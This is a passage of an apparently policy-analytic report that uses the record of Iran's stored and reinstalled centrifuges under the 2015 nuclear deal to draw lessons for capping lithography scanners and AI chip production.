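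In May 2023, the IAEA wrote that part of Hall B still held the excess centrifuges and equipment from all three enrichment plants, but it did not say how many centrifuges remained. Iran had announced in November 2022 that it would turn the building containing Hall B into a production area with eight enrichment units. The IAEA said each unit could hold up to 18 cascades, or 144 in all, so Iran would presumably have had to clear the store at some point. Iran had not begun installing the units by late May 2023.

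Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in before the campaign ended on 24 June. From satellite images, the IAEA concluded that the attacks had extensively damaged the Fuel Enrichment Plant and had probably hit its underground halls directly. It did not report separately on the stored machines. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) cites an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security that the attacks knocked out nearly 22,000 machines. The IAEA had counted more than 20,000 centrifuges installed in the three plants before the attacks, so the estimate probably leaves out most of those in storage. The institute's *Comprehensive updated assessment of Iranian nuclear sites* (2025) says that inspectors still had to verify, among other things, how many centrifuges Iran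 had built but never installed.

Iran may have moved some of the stored machines out of Hall B before the bombing. On the first day of the attacks, Iran's foreign minister wrote to Grossi that Iran would take "special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". The day before, Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June but never got there. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Nobody outside Iran can say publicly whether the plant contains centrifuges from storage.

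The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June 2025, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September they agreed on steps for resuming inspections, but Iran declared the agreement over in November. In February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that continuing threats made normal inspections impracticable. That month, Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) reported that satellite images of the bombed enrichment sites showed regular activity that inspectors could not explain. American and Israeli forces began attacking again on 28 February and damaged structures including the entrance buildings of the Fuel Enrichment Plant.

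In June 2026 the IAEA said it could not provide any information on Iran's current inventory of centrifuges. Its governing board demanded full access that month, but Iran ignored the demand, according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement by four Western powers. By November, inspectors had not returned to any of the sites bombed in June 2025. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that their only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The four powers said that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out of the damaged plants. If Iran let inspectors into Hall B, they could count what was left there, but they would have to rely largely on Iran's own records to explain anything missing.

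## How fast stored centrifuges went back into use

When the deal took effect, estimating Iran's breakout time meant guessing how quickly it could bring stored centrifuges back into use. In April 2015, President Obama promised that breakout would take at least a year for well over a decade (quoted in Misztal and Ruhe, *Iran's Short Breakout Time Under JCPOA 2.0*, 2022). In January 2016, Albright, Stricker and Kelleher-Vergantini gave a range of 7 to 13 months in *Implementation Day Report*. For the low figure, they assumed that Iran would take its IR-2m centrifuges out of Hall B and reinstall them, and they wanted anyone who promised more than 12 months to explain why Iran would not do so.

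### What the stored IR-2ms were worth

A rough sum shows how much depended on that assumption. In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, Olli Heinonen, a former deputy director-general of the IAEA, puts the work needed to make one bomb's worth of material from natural uranium at about 5,000 SWU. He puts the output of an IR-1 at 0.75 to 1 SWU a year. At the top of that range, the 5,060 IR-1s that Iran could keep running would take almost exactly a year:

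5,000 ÷ 5,060 = 0.99 years, or 12 months

With 1,000 IR-2ms added at about 4 SWU each, the time falls to

5,000 ÷ (5,060 + 4,000) = 0.55 years, or 6.6 months

With the earlier figures of 5,360 SWU for a bomb and 0.8 SWU for each IR-1, the time is 16 months without the stored IR-2ms and 8 months with them. The stored machines halve the time under both sets of figures.

This sum treats the IR-2ms as if they were running from the first day. Reinstalling them takes time, but the IR-1s go on enriching meanwhile, so the delay costs Iran less than it seems to. Suppose the IR-2ms start after *r* months and the whole job takes *t* months. Then

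5,060 · t/12 + 4,000 · (t − r)/12 = 5,000

which gives *t* = 6.6 + 0.44*r*. Each month spent on reinstallation adds only about 13 days to the breakout time. Misztal and Ruhe, who work for the American think tank JINSA, allow three weeks to take equipment out of storage and reinstall it. On that assumption the sum comes to just under seven months, close to the low figure that Albright and his co-authors gave.

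The calculation's largest omission is the enriched uranium Iran already has. Heinonen calculated that the 9,000 IR-1s Iran was running before the deal would need six or seven months to make one bomb's worth from natural uranium, but only three from Iran's stock of 3.5 percent material, then about eight tonnes. A small stock matters much less. He estimated that 500 kilograms would cut the time for 6,500 IR-1s from nine months to seven or eight. The calculation was therefore roughly right only as long as Iran observed the deal's 300-kilogram limit.

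The calculation also leaves out any undeclared centrifuges, which would shorten the time, and several factors that would lengthen it. Some machines might not survive storage and handling, and Iran would have to rearrange its cascades to enrich uranium to weapon grade, for which Misztal and Ruhe allow two weeks.

Whether seven months is dangerously short depends on how quickly other states can act. Heinonen divides the warning time a deal must provide into detection time and action time, the *d* and *a* of the third premise. If Iran did not hide a violation, he expected the IAEA to notice it within two weeks at worst and its governing board to take formal action one or two weeks later. If Iran did hide its work, inspectors might need three months to collect and confirm evidence from environmental samples. Misztal and Ruhe consider anything under two months dangerous because the United States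 and its partners might not detect a dash for a bomb and respond in time.

### Iran waits, then reinstalls two cascades

President Trump took the United States out of the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions. For the next 16 months Iran took nothing out of storage to expand its enrichment. It explained why in a note in the IAEA's *Communication dated 29 January 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). Iran wrote that some of the remaining parties had asked it to hold back, and that it had shown "strategic patience" for more than a year while it waited for them to make up for the lost trade. They had not done so. Iran described its later steps as a calibrated response that it would reverse if the others met their commitments.

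In May 2019 Iran announced that it would stop observing some of the limits. In July it exceeded the cap on its stock of enriched uranium and then began enriching above 3.67 percent. In September it moved on to the limits on centrifuge research and the machines in Hall B.

On 8 September, according to the IAEA (2019), Iran wrote that it would reinstall the pipes at the pilot plant for a cascade of 164 IR-2ms and another of 164 IR-4s. Inspectors found preparations under way the same day. By 25 September, the IAEA reported, technicians had begun putting centrifuges back, though they were still fitting the pipes. FDD, another American think tank, reports in its *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report Analysis* (2019) that both cascades were producing enriched uranium by 30 October. It also confirms that Iran had taken advanced centrifuges out of storage for the plant.

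Iran brought 328 machines, in two cascades, from storage to enrichment in at most 52 days, including work on the pipes. This is the best measurement of restart time in this case. The conditions were favourable because Iran's engineers already knew the machines and the layout from running both cascades at the pilot plant until the deal took effect.

By FDD's estimates, Iran's enrichment capacity rose by 36 percent that autumn, from 4,554 to 6,190 SWU a year. The two cascades of machines from storage provided 70 percent of the increase. Another 19 percent came from about 340 IR-1s at Fordow that Iran had kept spinning without uranium since 2016, and the remaining 11 percent came from new IR-6s, a more powerful model. FDD's estimate of breakout time fell from 8–12 months to 6–10 months.

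Iran had announced the move and inspectors had watched it, but the other states did not prevent it despite about seven weeks' notice. The United States had already restored its sanctions and had few left to threaten.

### Six cascades underground

In 2020 Iran began moving the advanced cascades from its pilot plant to the underground main plant. It had considered leaving them in place and installing equivalent machines underground, but the IAEA reported that it decided to transfer the existing ones. The pipes were ready by 2 September. On 27 September inspectors found that Iran had dismantled the IR-2m cascade at the pilot plant, and on 11 October they found a cascade of IR-2ms in place underground. Iran did not feed uranium into it until 14 November, according to the IAEA (2020). Unless Iran had another reason to wait, connecting the machines to the plant and preparing to run them took longer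 than mounting them. An estimate of restart time that counts only moving and mounting the machines would leave out more than half of the seven weeks from 27 September to 14 November.

Iran's parliament then ordered a much larger expansion, in the same law that ended the extra inspections. According to the English text in NIAC's *Iranian Parliament Bill on Nuclear Program*, the law required Iran's atomic energy organisation to start enriching with at least 1,000 IR-2ms within three months and to have 1,000 IR-6s within a year. Officials who refused to carry it out could face criminal penalties. The law received final approval on 2 December 2020, the same day Iran gave notice that it would install three more IR-2m cascades underground (IAEA, 2020).

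The first of the three cascades was enriching by 30 January 2021, according to the IAEA (2021). In mid-February Iran told the IAEA that it would install two more, bringing the planned total to six. By 7 March the IAEA had found three IR-2m cascades in use, a fourth installed and a fifth under construction. On 31 March, 696 IR-2ms were enriching in four cascades, according to an IAEA count quoted by Crisis Group. On 21 April the IAEA found all six cascades installed, with up to 1,044 machines.

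| Machines | Where they went | Notice to the IAEA | Enriching | Days from notice |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| 164 IR-2ms and 164 IR-4s | Pilot plant | 8 September 2019 | By 30 October 2019 | 52 |
| Second IR-2m cascade (174) | Main plant | 2 December 2020 | 30 January 2021 | 59 |
| Third IR-2m cascade (174) | Main plant | 2 December 2020 | By 7 March 2021 | 95 |
| Fourth IR-2m cascade (174) | Main plant | 2 December 2020 | By 31 March 2021 | 119 |
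| Fifth and sixth IR-2m cascades (348) | Main plant | 15 February 2021 | Installed by 21 April 2021 | 65 (to installation) |

Not all six IR-2m cascades were running on 21 April. An explosion had hit Natanz ten days earlier, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran’s Advanced Centrifuges* (2021) says the attack affected half of the IR-1 and IR-2m cascades. On 24 May the IAEA found only three of the six IR-2m cascades and 15 of the 30 IR-1 cascades in use. By August, five IR-2m cascades were enriching uranium, according to Voûte and Lincy.

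### Which machines came out of Hall B

The origin of these machines matters because only stored ones are evidence about storage. The two cascades of 2019 came from Hall B. The first underground IR-2m cascade came from the pilot plant, so most of its machines had probably left Hall B a year earlier. It had 174 positions, ten more than the old cascade, so Iran must have found a few machines elsewhere.

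The IAEA did not report where Iran got the 870 IR-2ms for the other five cascades. Most of them probably came from storage too. Iran had put about 1,170 IR-2ms into Hall B and used 164 of them in 2019, which left enough for five cascades with more than 100 to spare. Voûte and Lincy note that Iran had finished installing six large IR-2m cascades in the main plant by August 2013, so the Institute for Science and International Security calls the new ones a "build-back".

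Iran would also have struggled to make so many IR-2ms that winter. An explosion in July 2020 destroyed the centre at Natanz where Iran assembled centrifuges, and the institute thought sabotage had cut output to several hundred advanced machines a year. The IR-2m was especially hard to make because its bellows needed a high-strength steel that Iran had trouble buying abroad. In February 2021 the IAEA reported that Iran was making rotors for work outside the deal, but its examples were cascades at the pilot plant.

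Some evidence suggests that the IR-2ms Iran installed did not come from storage. The same IAEA report lists 97 IR-1s that Iran had taken from storage as replacements but no IR-2ms, although Iran had by then installed two of the five cascades. In January 2021, World Nuclear News' *Iran plans centrifuge expansion* reported that Iran planned to install 1,000 "new" IR-2ms, though "new" may only have meant additional. The IAEA could have used its recordings of Hall B to settle the question for the later cascades, but it lost access to them on 23 February.

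Iran had stored only about 164 IR-4s, enough for the cascade it rebuilt in 2019. By late May 2021 it had two IR-4 cascades in the main plant, with up to 348 machines, and about 130 more at the pilot plant. It must therefore have built at least 300 IR-4s since the deal took effect.

### How much of the delay was technical

Inspectors found the first stored cascades enriching 540 days after the American withdrawal. Iran spent no more than 52 of those days on reinstallation and waited the rest of the time for what it said were political reasons. Treating the full 18 months as the restart time of a stored centrifuge would therefore overstate it by a factor of ten.

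The winter of 2020–21 is a better guide to what Iran could do in a hurry, because its engineers had a legal deadline, which they missed. Three months after the law's final approval, Iran was enriching with about half of the 1,000 IR-2ms that parliament had demanded. Iran also missed the deadline if it is counted from 25 December, when the law formally took effect, because only 696 were in use at the end of March.

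Even so, the work does not look like an all-out effort. Until 15 February Iran had told the IAEA of only four IR-2m cascades, which could not have held 1,000 machines however fast the crews worked. In a television interview the day before the explosion, Ali-Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, claimed that Iran had activated 1,000 IR-2ms in three months, well above the IAEA's count of ten days earlier (MEMRI, *Iranian Nuclear Chief Ali-Akbar Salehi One Day Before Natanz Nuclear Facility Blast*, 2021). He also said that Iran was taking "slow and calculated steps" and had not used the IR-1s it removed under the deal. Officials have reasons to present slowness as restraint, but Iran did leave those IR-1s in storage.

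From 2 December to 21 April Iran installed five IR-2m cascades at an average of six machines a day, about the same rate as at the pilot plant in 2019. It was much faster in 2024. The Institute for Science and International Security (2024) counted nearly 7,400 advanced centrifuges at Natanz and Fordow in May and nearly 10,600 by 17 August, an increase of more than 30 a day. The comparison is not exact, because Iran may have built many of these machines beforehand and its crews had more practice by then. But it suggests that six a day was not Iran's limit once it had the machines and pipes to hand.

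Misztal and Ruhe allow three weeks for reinstallation, which looks too short against this record. They were writing about a revived deal under which Iran would have stored about 3,070 machines, roughly 1,860 of them advanced models. Reinstalling them all in three weeks would mean mounting nearly 150 a day. Iran removed IR-1s at about that rate in 2015, but it has not been seen reinstalling centrifuges anywhere near as fast, and Misztal and Ruhe do not explain their figure. The steps they list also add up to 26 weeks, or six months, slightly less than the 6.5 months they give as the total.

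In February 2021, Albright and colleagues assumed, more cautiously, that Iran would add two IR-2m cascades a month during a breakout. This was nearly twice Iran's actual pace at the time but far below its pace in 2024.

By the earlier calculation, if Iran had reinstalled 1,000 IR-2ms at six a day and needed a few more weeks to start each cascade, it would have taken about eight months to produce one bomb's worth of material from natural uranium. At 30 a day, it would have taken about seven months. Obama's estimate of a year was therefore fair only if Iran left its best machines in storage. Albright and his co-authors gave a better estimate in 2016, 7 to 13 months, because they allowed for both cases.

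By the time Iran reinstalled the IR-2ms in large numbers, however, its uranium stock mattered more. Albright and colleagues put the breakout time at about three months in late February 2021, when only two IR-2m cascades were enriching underground. Iran then had more than 14 times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed. About 900 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride at 4.5 percent would have been enough, with further enrichment, for one bomb, and Iran had some 2,800 kilograms at between 2 and 4.5 percent. Much of it came from IR-1s that Iran had never had to store. Storing surplus machines had little effect on this route to a bomb, because the permitted machines could build up a reserve by themselves once Iran ignored the stockpile limit. Permitted scanners could likewise build up a reserve of chips if an agreement capped the number of machines but did not limit chip stockpiles.

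### New machines overtake the stored ones

The law of December 2020 allows a comparison between stored and new machines because it set the same target for two models, 1,000 IR-2ms and 1,000 IR-6s, and made one organisation responsible for both. Iran had more than 1,000 IR-2ms in storage but had to build nearly all of the IR-6s. Iran installed the IR-2ms in less than five months. In February 2022, 14 months after the law, Misztal and Ruhe counted only 330 IR-6s in operation. *Video Walk-Through of Iran’s New Interim Centrifuge Assembly Center* (Albright and Burkhard, 2022) describes significant delays to Iran's plans for advanced centrifuges and gives the missed IR-6 target as an example.

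The comparison between the stored IR-2ms and the new IR-6s is imperfect. The law allowed more time for the IR-6s, Iran had less experience with them, and saboteurs had struck both the assembly centre and, in June 2021, the parts workshop at Karaj. But the sabotage also shows an advantage of storage, because attacks on workshops delayed the new machines and could not affect the finished IR-2ms. According to the Arms Control Association, Iran's spokesman once claimed that the country could make up to 60 advanced centrifuges a day. At that rate, it could have built 1,000 IR-6s in under three weeks.

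Stored machines are therefore most valuable to an owner who cannot easily get new ones. Chipmakers would be in that position if ASML and its competitors stopped delivering scanners under a cap. A party that wanted to expand quickly would then have almost no source of scanners except its sealed ones.

Storage gave Iran an advantage for about a year. By November 2021 Iran had 2,101 advanced centrifuges installed, and fewer than half were reinstalled IR-2ms. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that these machines could do about 48 percent more enrichment than the 6,290 IR-1s then installed. In August 2022, Crisis Group reports, Iran announced another six IR-2m cascades. It could not have had many more than 100 IR-2ms left in storage, so it would have had to build almost all of the machines for them. Figures from Iran Watch, an American research project, imply that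 Iran installed more than 13,000 advanced centrifuges at its declared sites between February 2021 and May 2025. The stock of advanced machines in Hall B, about 1,330, was a tenth of that number.

The deal had made this growth possible by letting Iran continue its research, including tests of the IR-6 in small cascades from the first year. By November 2019, Iran had installed seven types of centrifuge at the pilot plant that the deal did not allow there, which the institute took as a sign that development had continued throughout. The institute concluded that states can limit centrifuge research only by stopping it. FDD similarly argues that Iran could dismantle the cascades it had added but would keep the experience of running them.

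Better models also made most of the stored machines hardly worth reinstalling. The institute estimates that an IR-6 in a full cascade does about 5.25 SWU a year. The advanced models fit the existing cascade pipes, so Iran could get at least five times as much enrichment from the same position by replacing an IR-1 with an IR-6. Iran did plan to bring back some IR-1s. According to the IAEA (2021), it announced six extra cascades of them in April 2021, with 1,024 machines, but six weeks later it had not begun to install any. The institute's estimate of Iran's total stock of IR-1s implies that nearly 10,000 were still in storage at the end of that year.

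## Storage, disablement and destruction compared

Instead of putting Iran's surplus centrifuges in sealed storage, the negotiators could have agreed to leave them idle in place, disable them, send them abroad or destroy them. The options differ in how much work the owner must do to reverse them and how much of that work inspectors can see.

| Option | What the owner must do to undo it | What inspectors would see |
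|---|---|---|
| Idle in place | Switch the machines on and reconnect any missing pipes | Machines running, with little or no sign beforehand |
| Sealed storage | Break the seals, then move, mount and connect the machines | A broken seal at the store, then weeks of work in the plant |
| Disablement | Make or buy the missing parts and repair the machines | Repairs to the machines, but perhaps not the purchase of parts |
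| Storage abroad | Get the host country's consent, or replace what it holds | A return shipment |
| Destruction | Build or buy new machines | Nothing at the old site, so they must watch factories and imports |

### How hard each option is to reverse

Iran once proposed a measure even weaker than idling. Albright (2014) told the US Senate in *Next Steps to Achieve a Comprehensive Deal* that Iran had offered to keep all its centrifuges but run them more slowly and feed them less uranium. This could have cut their output by as much as a third, but Iran could have restored it in a day. Western negotiators rejected the idea.

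Idle machines take little longer to restart. In April 2018 Salehi, Iran's nuclear chief, said that Iran could resume enriching to 20 percent at Fordow in four days, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Iran Continues to Advance Nuclear Program*. Salehi had reason to make the threat sound immediate, but the deal had left 1,044 centrifuges in place at Fordow, so Iran would not have had to move any. Iran took up to 52 days to bring two cascades back from storage in 2019.

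Disablement is not necessarily more secure than storage. Albright, who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, uses the word for steps that delay a restart without destroying any equipment. His institute tried to design such steps for Iran's centrifuge plants, including the removal of pipes, and concluded that Iran could reverse them with less than six months of diligent work. He warned that even this estimate might be too long, because nobody had ever disabled a centrifuge plant. How long disablement lasts depends on which parts are missing and whether the owner can replace them.

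The deal used storage abroad for heavy water, which the reactor at Arak needed. Iran could keep 130 tonnes. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Iran exceeded this limit twice in 2016, by about 900 kilograms in February and 100 kilograms in November. Iran argued that it could keep the excess because it had no buyer, but the other parties disagreed. Both times, Iran shipped heavy water to Oman within days, and the IAEA verified it there. Iran would have needed Oman's help to get this heavy water back, but it could also make more at its own plant. Storage abroad restrains an owner much more if the owner cannot make or buy a replacement.

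Destroying the surplus centrifuges in 2016 would have removed a head start but not Iran's ability to enrich uranium, because Iran could build new ones. A chipmaker that scrapped its scanners, by contrast, would depend on outside suppliers to replace them.

Israel and the United States eventually destroyed much of Iran's enrichment programme by force. In October 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the agency had seen no work to repair or rebuild any of the damaged facilities since June 2025, according to the Associated Press's *Iran hasn’t tried to repair nuclear facilities damaged in US strikes* (2026). Those 16 months are far longer than Iran needed to reinstall stored machines. But inspectors have not been back to the bombed plants, so they cannot confirm which machines the attacks destroyed. If a state destroys equipment under an agreement, inspectors can count it beforehand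 and check the remains.

### The Arak reactor vessel

The deal did require Iran to permanently ruin one major piece of equipment, the calandria of the reactor it was building at Arak. The calandria was a large vessel at the reactor's centre, with about 175 channels for fuel and control rods. The reactor would run on natural uranium and produce plutonium, the other material used in nuclear bombs. In December 2014 it was almost 90 percent complete, and Albright estimated that it could make up to nine kilograms of plutonium a year.

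Under one proposal, Iran would have left the vessel in place and run the reactor at lower power on enriched fuel. Albright called this unacceptable if the vessel and the original heat exchangers stayed as they were, because Iran could easily return to natural uranium and full power. He wanted Iran to make the vessel unusable or send it abroad.

The text that the UN Security Council endorsed required Iran to remove the vessel and fill its openings with concrete, so that the IAEA could verify that no reactor would ever use it. Iran could keep the ruined vessel. On 16 January 2016 the IAEA (2016) confirmed that Iran had removed the vessel and filled its openings.

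Iran had bargained over how to disable the vessel. In MEMRI's *Iran's Atomic Energy Organization Spokesman Kamalvandi Explains What Is Being Done* (2016), a translated television interview, the spokesman says that the other side first wanted the vessel cut into several parts. Iran refused because it wanted to preserve the vessel whole "as a symbol of our nuclear industry". Filling it with concrete ended its use as surely as cutting it up would have, and was easier for Iran to accept.

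Besides sanctions relief, Iran got a promise from the six powers to help rebuild the reactor to a new design, with at most half the original power, that would not make weapon-grade plutonium in normal operation. Iran put the fuel it had already made for the old design into monitored storage, and had to convert or exchange it only when the new reactor was working. Salehi later called the redesign a golden opportunity. Iran's consent to ruining the vessel is therefore weak evidence that it would have destroyed its centrifuges for sanctions relief alone. But it suggests that owners may give up a machine permanently if they get a newer one that the other parties consider safe.

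In a January 2019 interview, translated in MEMRI's *Iran's Nuclear Chief Salehi* (2019), Salehi said that Iran had bought duplicates of the vessel's tubes before filling the originals with cement. By his account, Iran expected the West to break its promises and wanted to be able to "go back faster if needed". Radio Farda reports that he said only he and Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei knew. He said he had kept quiet during the negotiations because the other side would have told Iran to fill the duplicates too.

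Spare tubes are not a complete vessel, and Salehi did not say how long Iran would have needed to build one. Still, the IAEA learned nothing about the spares when it correctly verified that the old vessel was useless. A chipmaker could likewise scrap a scanner but keep the parts that are hardest to obtain, unless the agreement required it to declare them.

### Why Iran kept its centrifuges

Critics of the deal wanted the surplus centrifuges treated more like the reactor vessel. According to The Tower, political scientist Alan Kuperman objected that Iran would keep 14,000 of them in the country rather than destroy or export them. Albright told senators in December 2014 that the excess machines "should ideally be destroyed", because Iran could otherwise rebuild its original capacity.

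Albright was closer to the negotiators than this suggests. In January 2014 his institute had proposed that Iran disable its excess centrifuges so that they would take at least a month to restart, and store them under IAEA monitoring. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The “Dismantlement” SNAFU* (2014) pointed this out to commentators who were citing the institute's report as a case against storage. By December Albright wanted a delay of six to twelve months, and proposed achieving it by destroying selected equipment, such as valves and gauges for pressure and flow. Iran had imported much of this equipment in breach of export controls or sanctions, so it would have had to smuggle in replacements. The deal required Iran to store the valves and pressure gauges in Hall B with the centrifuges.

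The most obvious reason negotiators accepted storage was that Iran refused to destroy its centrifuges, as President Hassan Rouhani said on CNN in January 2014. Iran had put billions of dollars and great national pride into the machines, according to The New York Times' *U.S. Hopes Face-Saving Plan Offers a Path to a Nuclear Pact* (2014), and its military was among the opponents of a deal. Robert Einhorn, a former American negotiator, warned that the face-saving plan to remove only the pipes would be credible only if Iran could not restore operations for a considerable time.

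The negotiators later decided to remove the machines instead. Albright (2015), in *Evaluating Key Components of a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, called monitored storage "a major gain", because Iran could have reconnected the machines relatively quickly if they had been left in place. He also argued that keeping the surplus as spares would leave Iran with no need to make or import more centrifuges of the same models.

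The need for spares justifies storing only some of the IR-1s, since Iran had far more than it would have used up while the limit applied. It does not justify storing the IR-2ms, because the deal allowed no IR-2m cascades that could have used them as replacements.

Storage also suited a deal in which the other side could withdraw its concessions within weeks. If Iran had destroyed its surplus centrifuges, its threats would have been weaker when the United States restored sanctions in 2018. Those threats did not keep the United States in the deal, but knowing it could make them may have helped persuade Iran to sign.

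### Would destruction have worked better?

Albright warned in 2014 that Iran might reinstall its centrifuges without openly racing for a bomb, claiming that the United States had not kept its commitments. He wrote that Iran could then reassure other states about its intentions and make a meaningful American response difficult. Iran began doing much the same in September 2019.

Ernest Moniz, the Obama administration's energy secretary, told the Senate that Iran would need two to three years to reinstall everything it had dismantled. Albright (2015), in *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, converts this to a rate of between two and just over three cascades a month, and cites another of the six powers that expected no more than two. In the winter of 2020–21 Iran managed only a little over one a month.

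But Iran did not need everything back. Its stored IR-2ms were enough to fill about seven cascades, and at the rates that these governments assumed, it could have reinstalled all of them in two to four months. Albright therefore urged the United States to have the IR-2ms dismantled so that they would be difficult, "if not impossible", to redeploy. He also noted that Iran did not seem to have to remove all the equipment at Natanz for feeding uranium into the cascades and withdrawing it, which would make reinstallation faster.

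Later events support his focus on the IR-2ms more than his case for destroying the whole surplus. Iran left most of its surplus IR-1s in storage, so destroying them would have changed little. Destroying the advanced machines would have delayed Iran's expansion, but probably by a year at most, because Iran was soon installing newly built ones.

The negotiators might therefore have done better to insist on destroying the advanced machines and let Iran store the rest. Iran might not have agreed, since those were the machines it most wanted back. An agreement on scanners could face the same difficulty if it singled out EUV machines for destruction.

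### Which restraints lasted

North Korea is often cited as a warning about reversible measures. It froze its plutonium facilities at Yongbyon under a 1994 agreement with the United States, but broke the seals in 2002. Albright notes that ten years after signing, it had renounced the agreement and was building nuclear weapons. In 2007 it accepted disablement steps at Yongbyon. Albright said in his 2014 testimony that some American policymakers tended to exaggerate how hard these steps would be to undo, and that North Korea reversed several of them relatively quickly. The case is a reason to distrust optimistic estimates of how long reversal would take, but it does not provide a better estimate for centrifuges, because Albright gave no restart times and the steps applied to plutonium facilities.

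Restart times and inspection records from other cases would allow a stronger test of which restraints last. Iran's enrichment equipment had been under seal once before, from 2003 to 2006. States inactivated and later destroyed chemical weapons factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the United States and Russia agreed in 1997 to monitor plutonium reactors they had shut down. Without that evidence, any conclusion has to rest mainly on the Iranian deal.

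Within that deal, Iran treated the same model of centrifuge differently depending on where it was. In 2019 it began enriching with the IR-1s it had kept spinning at Fordow, but used those stored in Hall B only as spares. The effort of reinstalling an outdated machine may have been enough to keep it in storage, though Iran did reinstall the more powerful IR-2ms. Iran may also have chosen the Fordow machines because that site was better protected from attack.

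## How many scanners a cap on AI chips would make surplus

A limit of 5,060 centrifuges was enough to define the surplus at Iran's main plant because a centrifuge does only one job. But a scanner prints whatever pattern is on its mask, so the same machine can print AI accelerators one week and phone processors the next. Chipmakers also use EUV scanners to make memory, including the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need and the ordinary memory in laptops.

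### What makes a scanner excess

A cap on AI chips alone might not idle any scanners, because a factory that reached its limit could switch to making phone processors. The reverse switch is also possible. When TSMC's lines for 3-nanometre chips, the generation that most new AI accelerators use, were full, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) calculated in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* how many more accelerators TSMC could make by taking wafers away from smartphones. The owner of a scanner that prints phone chips can therefore move it to AI chips, and can do so faster than returning a sealed scanner to use.

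By contrast, a cap on the number of scanners, like the nuclear deal's cap on centrifuges, could fail to limit AI chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12 percent of the world's most advanced logic wafers in 2025. If an agreement had sealed four fifths of the scanners that print those wafers, the remaining fifth could still have printed all of that year's AI logic. The whole cut would have fallen on chips for phones and PCs, since TSMC was giving AI customers priority by 2026.

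An agreement would therefore need a ceiling for AI chips and a quota for all other chips. A scanner would be excess if its owner did not need it to make the chips allowed under both limits. Setting the quota would mean deciding how many phones and computers the world may have, which the Iran nuclear negotiators never had to do.

Scanner limits will affect AI more directly as AI takes a larger share of chip output. Chiam and colleagues expect it to take just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. These figures are not comparable with Epoch AI's, because they cover only the newest generation and include the processors and networking chips used alongside the accelerators.

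Limits on other equipment would affect almost nothing but AI. In 2025 the same four designers used more than 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of CoWoS, TSMC's method of packaging memory and logic together. But packaging is easier to expand or move than lithography. TSMC has already outsourced some of its packaging, and Intel offers an alternative method.

### How many scanners there are

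Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview that chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV scanners. ASML's deliveries suggest a higher number. Its slides, published by EUV Litho (2023), imply that it had shipped 181 production scanners by the end of 2022. *Financial performance*, part of its annual report, lists sales of 44 in 2024 and 48 in 2025. If 2023 was similar, ASML had shipped about 320 by the end of 2025. Some of those machines may be in research centres or out of use, which could explain the difference.

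The total should pass 380 by the end of 2026, because ASML (2026) puts its EUV capacity for the year at around 65 scanners. The figure excludes High-NA scanners, newer EUV machines that print finer patterns. Bits&Chips' *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year end* counts ten of those running at four customers.

The DUV machines that matter most for AI chips are immersion scanners, which sharpen the image by projecting it through a film of water. ASML can build about 130 a year, so in two and a half years it can build as many as all the EUV scanners it had shipped by the end of 2025. The number in use is harder to establish because chipmakers have bought immersion scanners for about two decades and old machines change hands. ASML alone sold 17 used lithography systems of all kinds in the first half of 2026.

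The two kinds of scanner are also in different places. EUV machines belong to a handful of companies, mostly in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, and China has been unable to buy any. But China took 33 percent of the machines ASML sold in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*. A cap on EUV machines alone would therefore require nothing of China, and a cap on both kinds would need a rule for how many of the other scanners count as one EUV machine.

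### From scanners to chips

The number of AI chips that a group of scanners can print each month is

good chips per month = (N × P ÷ L) × G

N is the number of scanners, and P is the number of wafer passes each scanner can make in a month. L is the number of passes each finished wafer needs, and G is the number of good chips on each finished wafer. The values below are for Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 accelerator.

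| Term | Value | Source |
|---|---:|---|
| N, scanners | 1 | Chosen for the example |
| P, passes per scanner per month | 49,000 | Patel: 75 wafers an hour, running 90 percent of the time |
| L, EUV passes per wafer | 20 | Patel |
| G, good chips per wafer | 6.4 | Derived from Chiam and colleagues |

The value of G, 6.4 Rubins per wafer, comes from the smartphone calculation, in which Chiam and colleagues estimate that a quarter of the year's 437,000 smartphone wafers would yield about 700,000 Rubins. G is low partly because the pieces of silicon in AI chips are large and many of them fail testing. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the share that pass at 50 to 85 percent for advanced chips.

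One scanner can therefore print the main logic for (49,000 ÷ 20) × 6.4, or about 15,700 Rubins a month. It could print about 34,000 of Google's TPU v7, which fits nearly 14 chips on a wafer. If a cap counted chips without weighting them by performance, the number of surplus scanners would vary widely with the chip design.

Each accelerator also needs memory and supporting chips, which take up scanner time elsewhere. By Patel's figures, making enough Rubins to fill a one-gigawatt data centre takes 1.1 million EUV passes for the 3-nanometre logic, and about 2 million in total with memory and older logic. Most of the additional passes are for the 170,000 memory wafers. If all of these passes are counted, one scanner supports about 8,600 Rubins a month, or about 100,000 a year.

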